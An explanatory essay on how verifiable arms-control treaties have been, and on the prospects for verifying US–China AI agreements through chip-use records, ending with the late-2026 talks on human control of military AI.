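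In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure how much verification treaties contain. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 during a two-day research event organized by a center at Uppsala University in April 2026. The score combines six features, such as how many verification methods a treaty has, how much inspectors can see and whether a state can refuse them.

| Agreement | Score |
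|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics and note that the highest scores mostly belong to treaties between two equal powers. These treaties also limited missiles, which are relatively easy to count, so we can't tell from the scores whether politics or observability made the difference. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and some results look odd. For example, the Antarctic Treaty scores only 17 even though it lets observers go anywhere on the continent at any time.

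### Two agreements that came before good verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, partly because his advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. That fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a weapon of little value needs little monitoring.

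But Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in biological weapons. After signing, they expanded a secret program that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

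Governments later spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. He adds that these disputes were harder to settle because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. States signed without inspections for political reasons, but the Soviet program stayed hidden for so long partly because such work is hard to observe.

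The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on a group of gases that included nitrous oxide, although a government's estimate of how much nitrous oxide its farm fields emit can be wrong by a factor of three. Negotiators could tolerate this because most of the emissions were carbon dioxide from fuel, changes in emissions over time were better known than the amounts emitted, and a country had little to gain by cheating.

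Poor measurement also did not cause the protocol's biggest failures. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Canada withdrew after its own inventory showed that its emissions were far above its target.

These two cases show that states sometimes sign agreements they cannot verify well. But the states that signed expected to lose little if others cheated, so the cases are a poor guide to AI if governments come to see it as decisive.

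### Two forecasts for AI

In his 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker thought that preparation could make the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements no worse than those governments had managed with nuclear weapons. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

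Daley worries that better monitoring could make agreement harder. He considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Even simple records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are, especially when analysts combine the records with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could also store the records and use better AI to learn more from them later.

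Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying shares less data, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. To slow the loop, he wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from unrelated information and let the inspected side check what was collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow tasks, but he says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

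Baker and Daley disagree about how much information each gain in certainty exposes. Baker hopes engineers can reduce that exposure before negotiations begin, while Daley thinks AI may increase it faster than they can reduce it. The INF Treaty partly supports Baker's view, because the two sides settled the CargoScan dispute within weeks and did not keep demanding more access. But an X-ray image of a missile canister holds far less information than years of data-center records. Daley's loop is plausible, though no AI agreement exists on which to test it.

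### US–China AI talks by late November 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, but they have announced no limit on AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also involve sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

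Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. On November 20 Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

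Most of this needs little or no verification. Each government can see whether the other attends meetings, responds on the incident channel and shares its testing methods. It cannot be sure that the other reports every incident, although victims abroad may reveal some.

The military understanding would be very hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile launch but cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target. Inspectors would need access to command systems, which are among the most secret things a military owns. Even then, they might find an officer who formally makes the decision but approves every recommendation within a second. Both governments may want to keep humans in control for their own safety, in which case the understanding could hold without inspections. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's military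 wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to reduce the human role.

Nobody can say whether the guardrails would need verifying until the two governments decide what they are.
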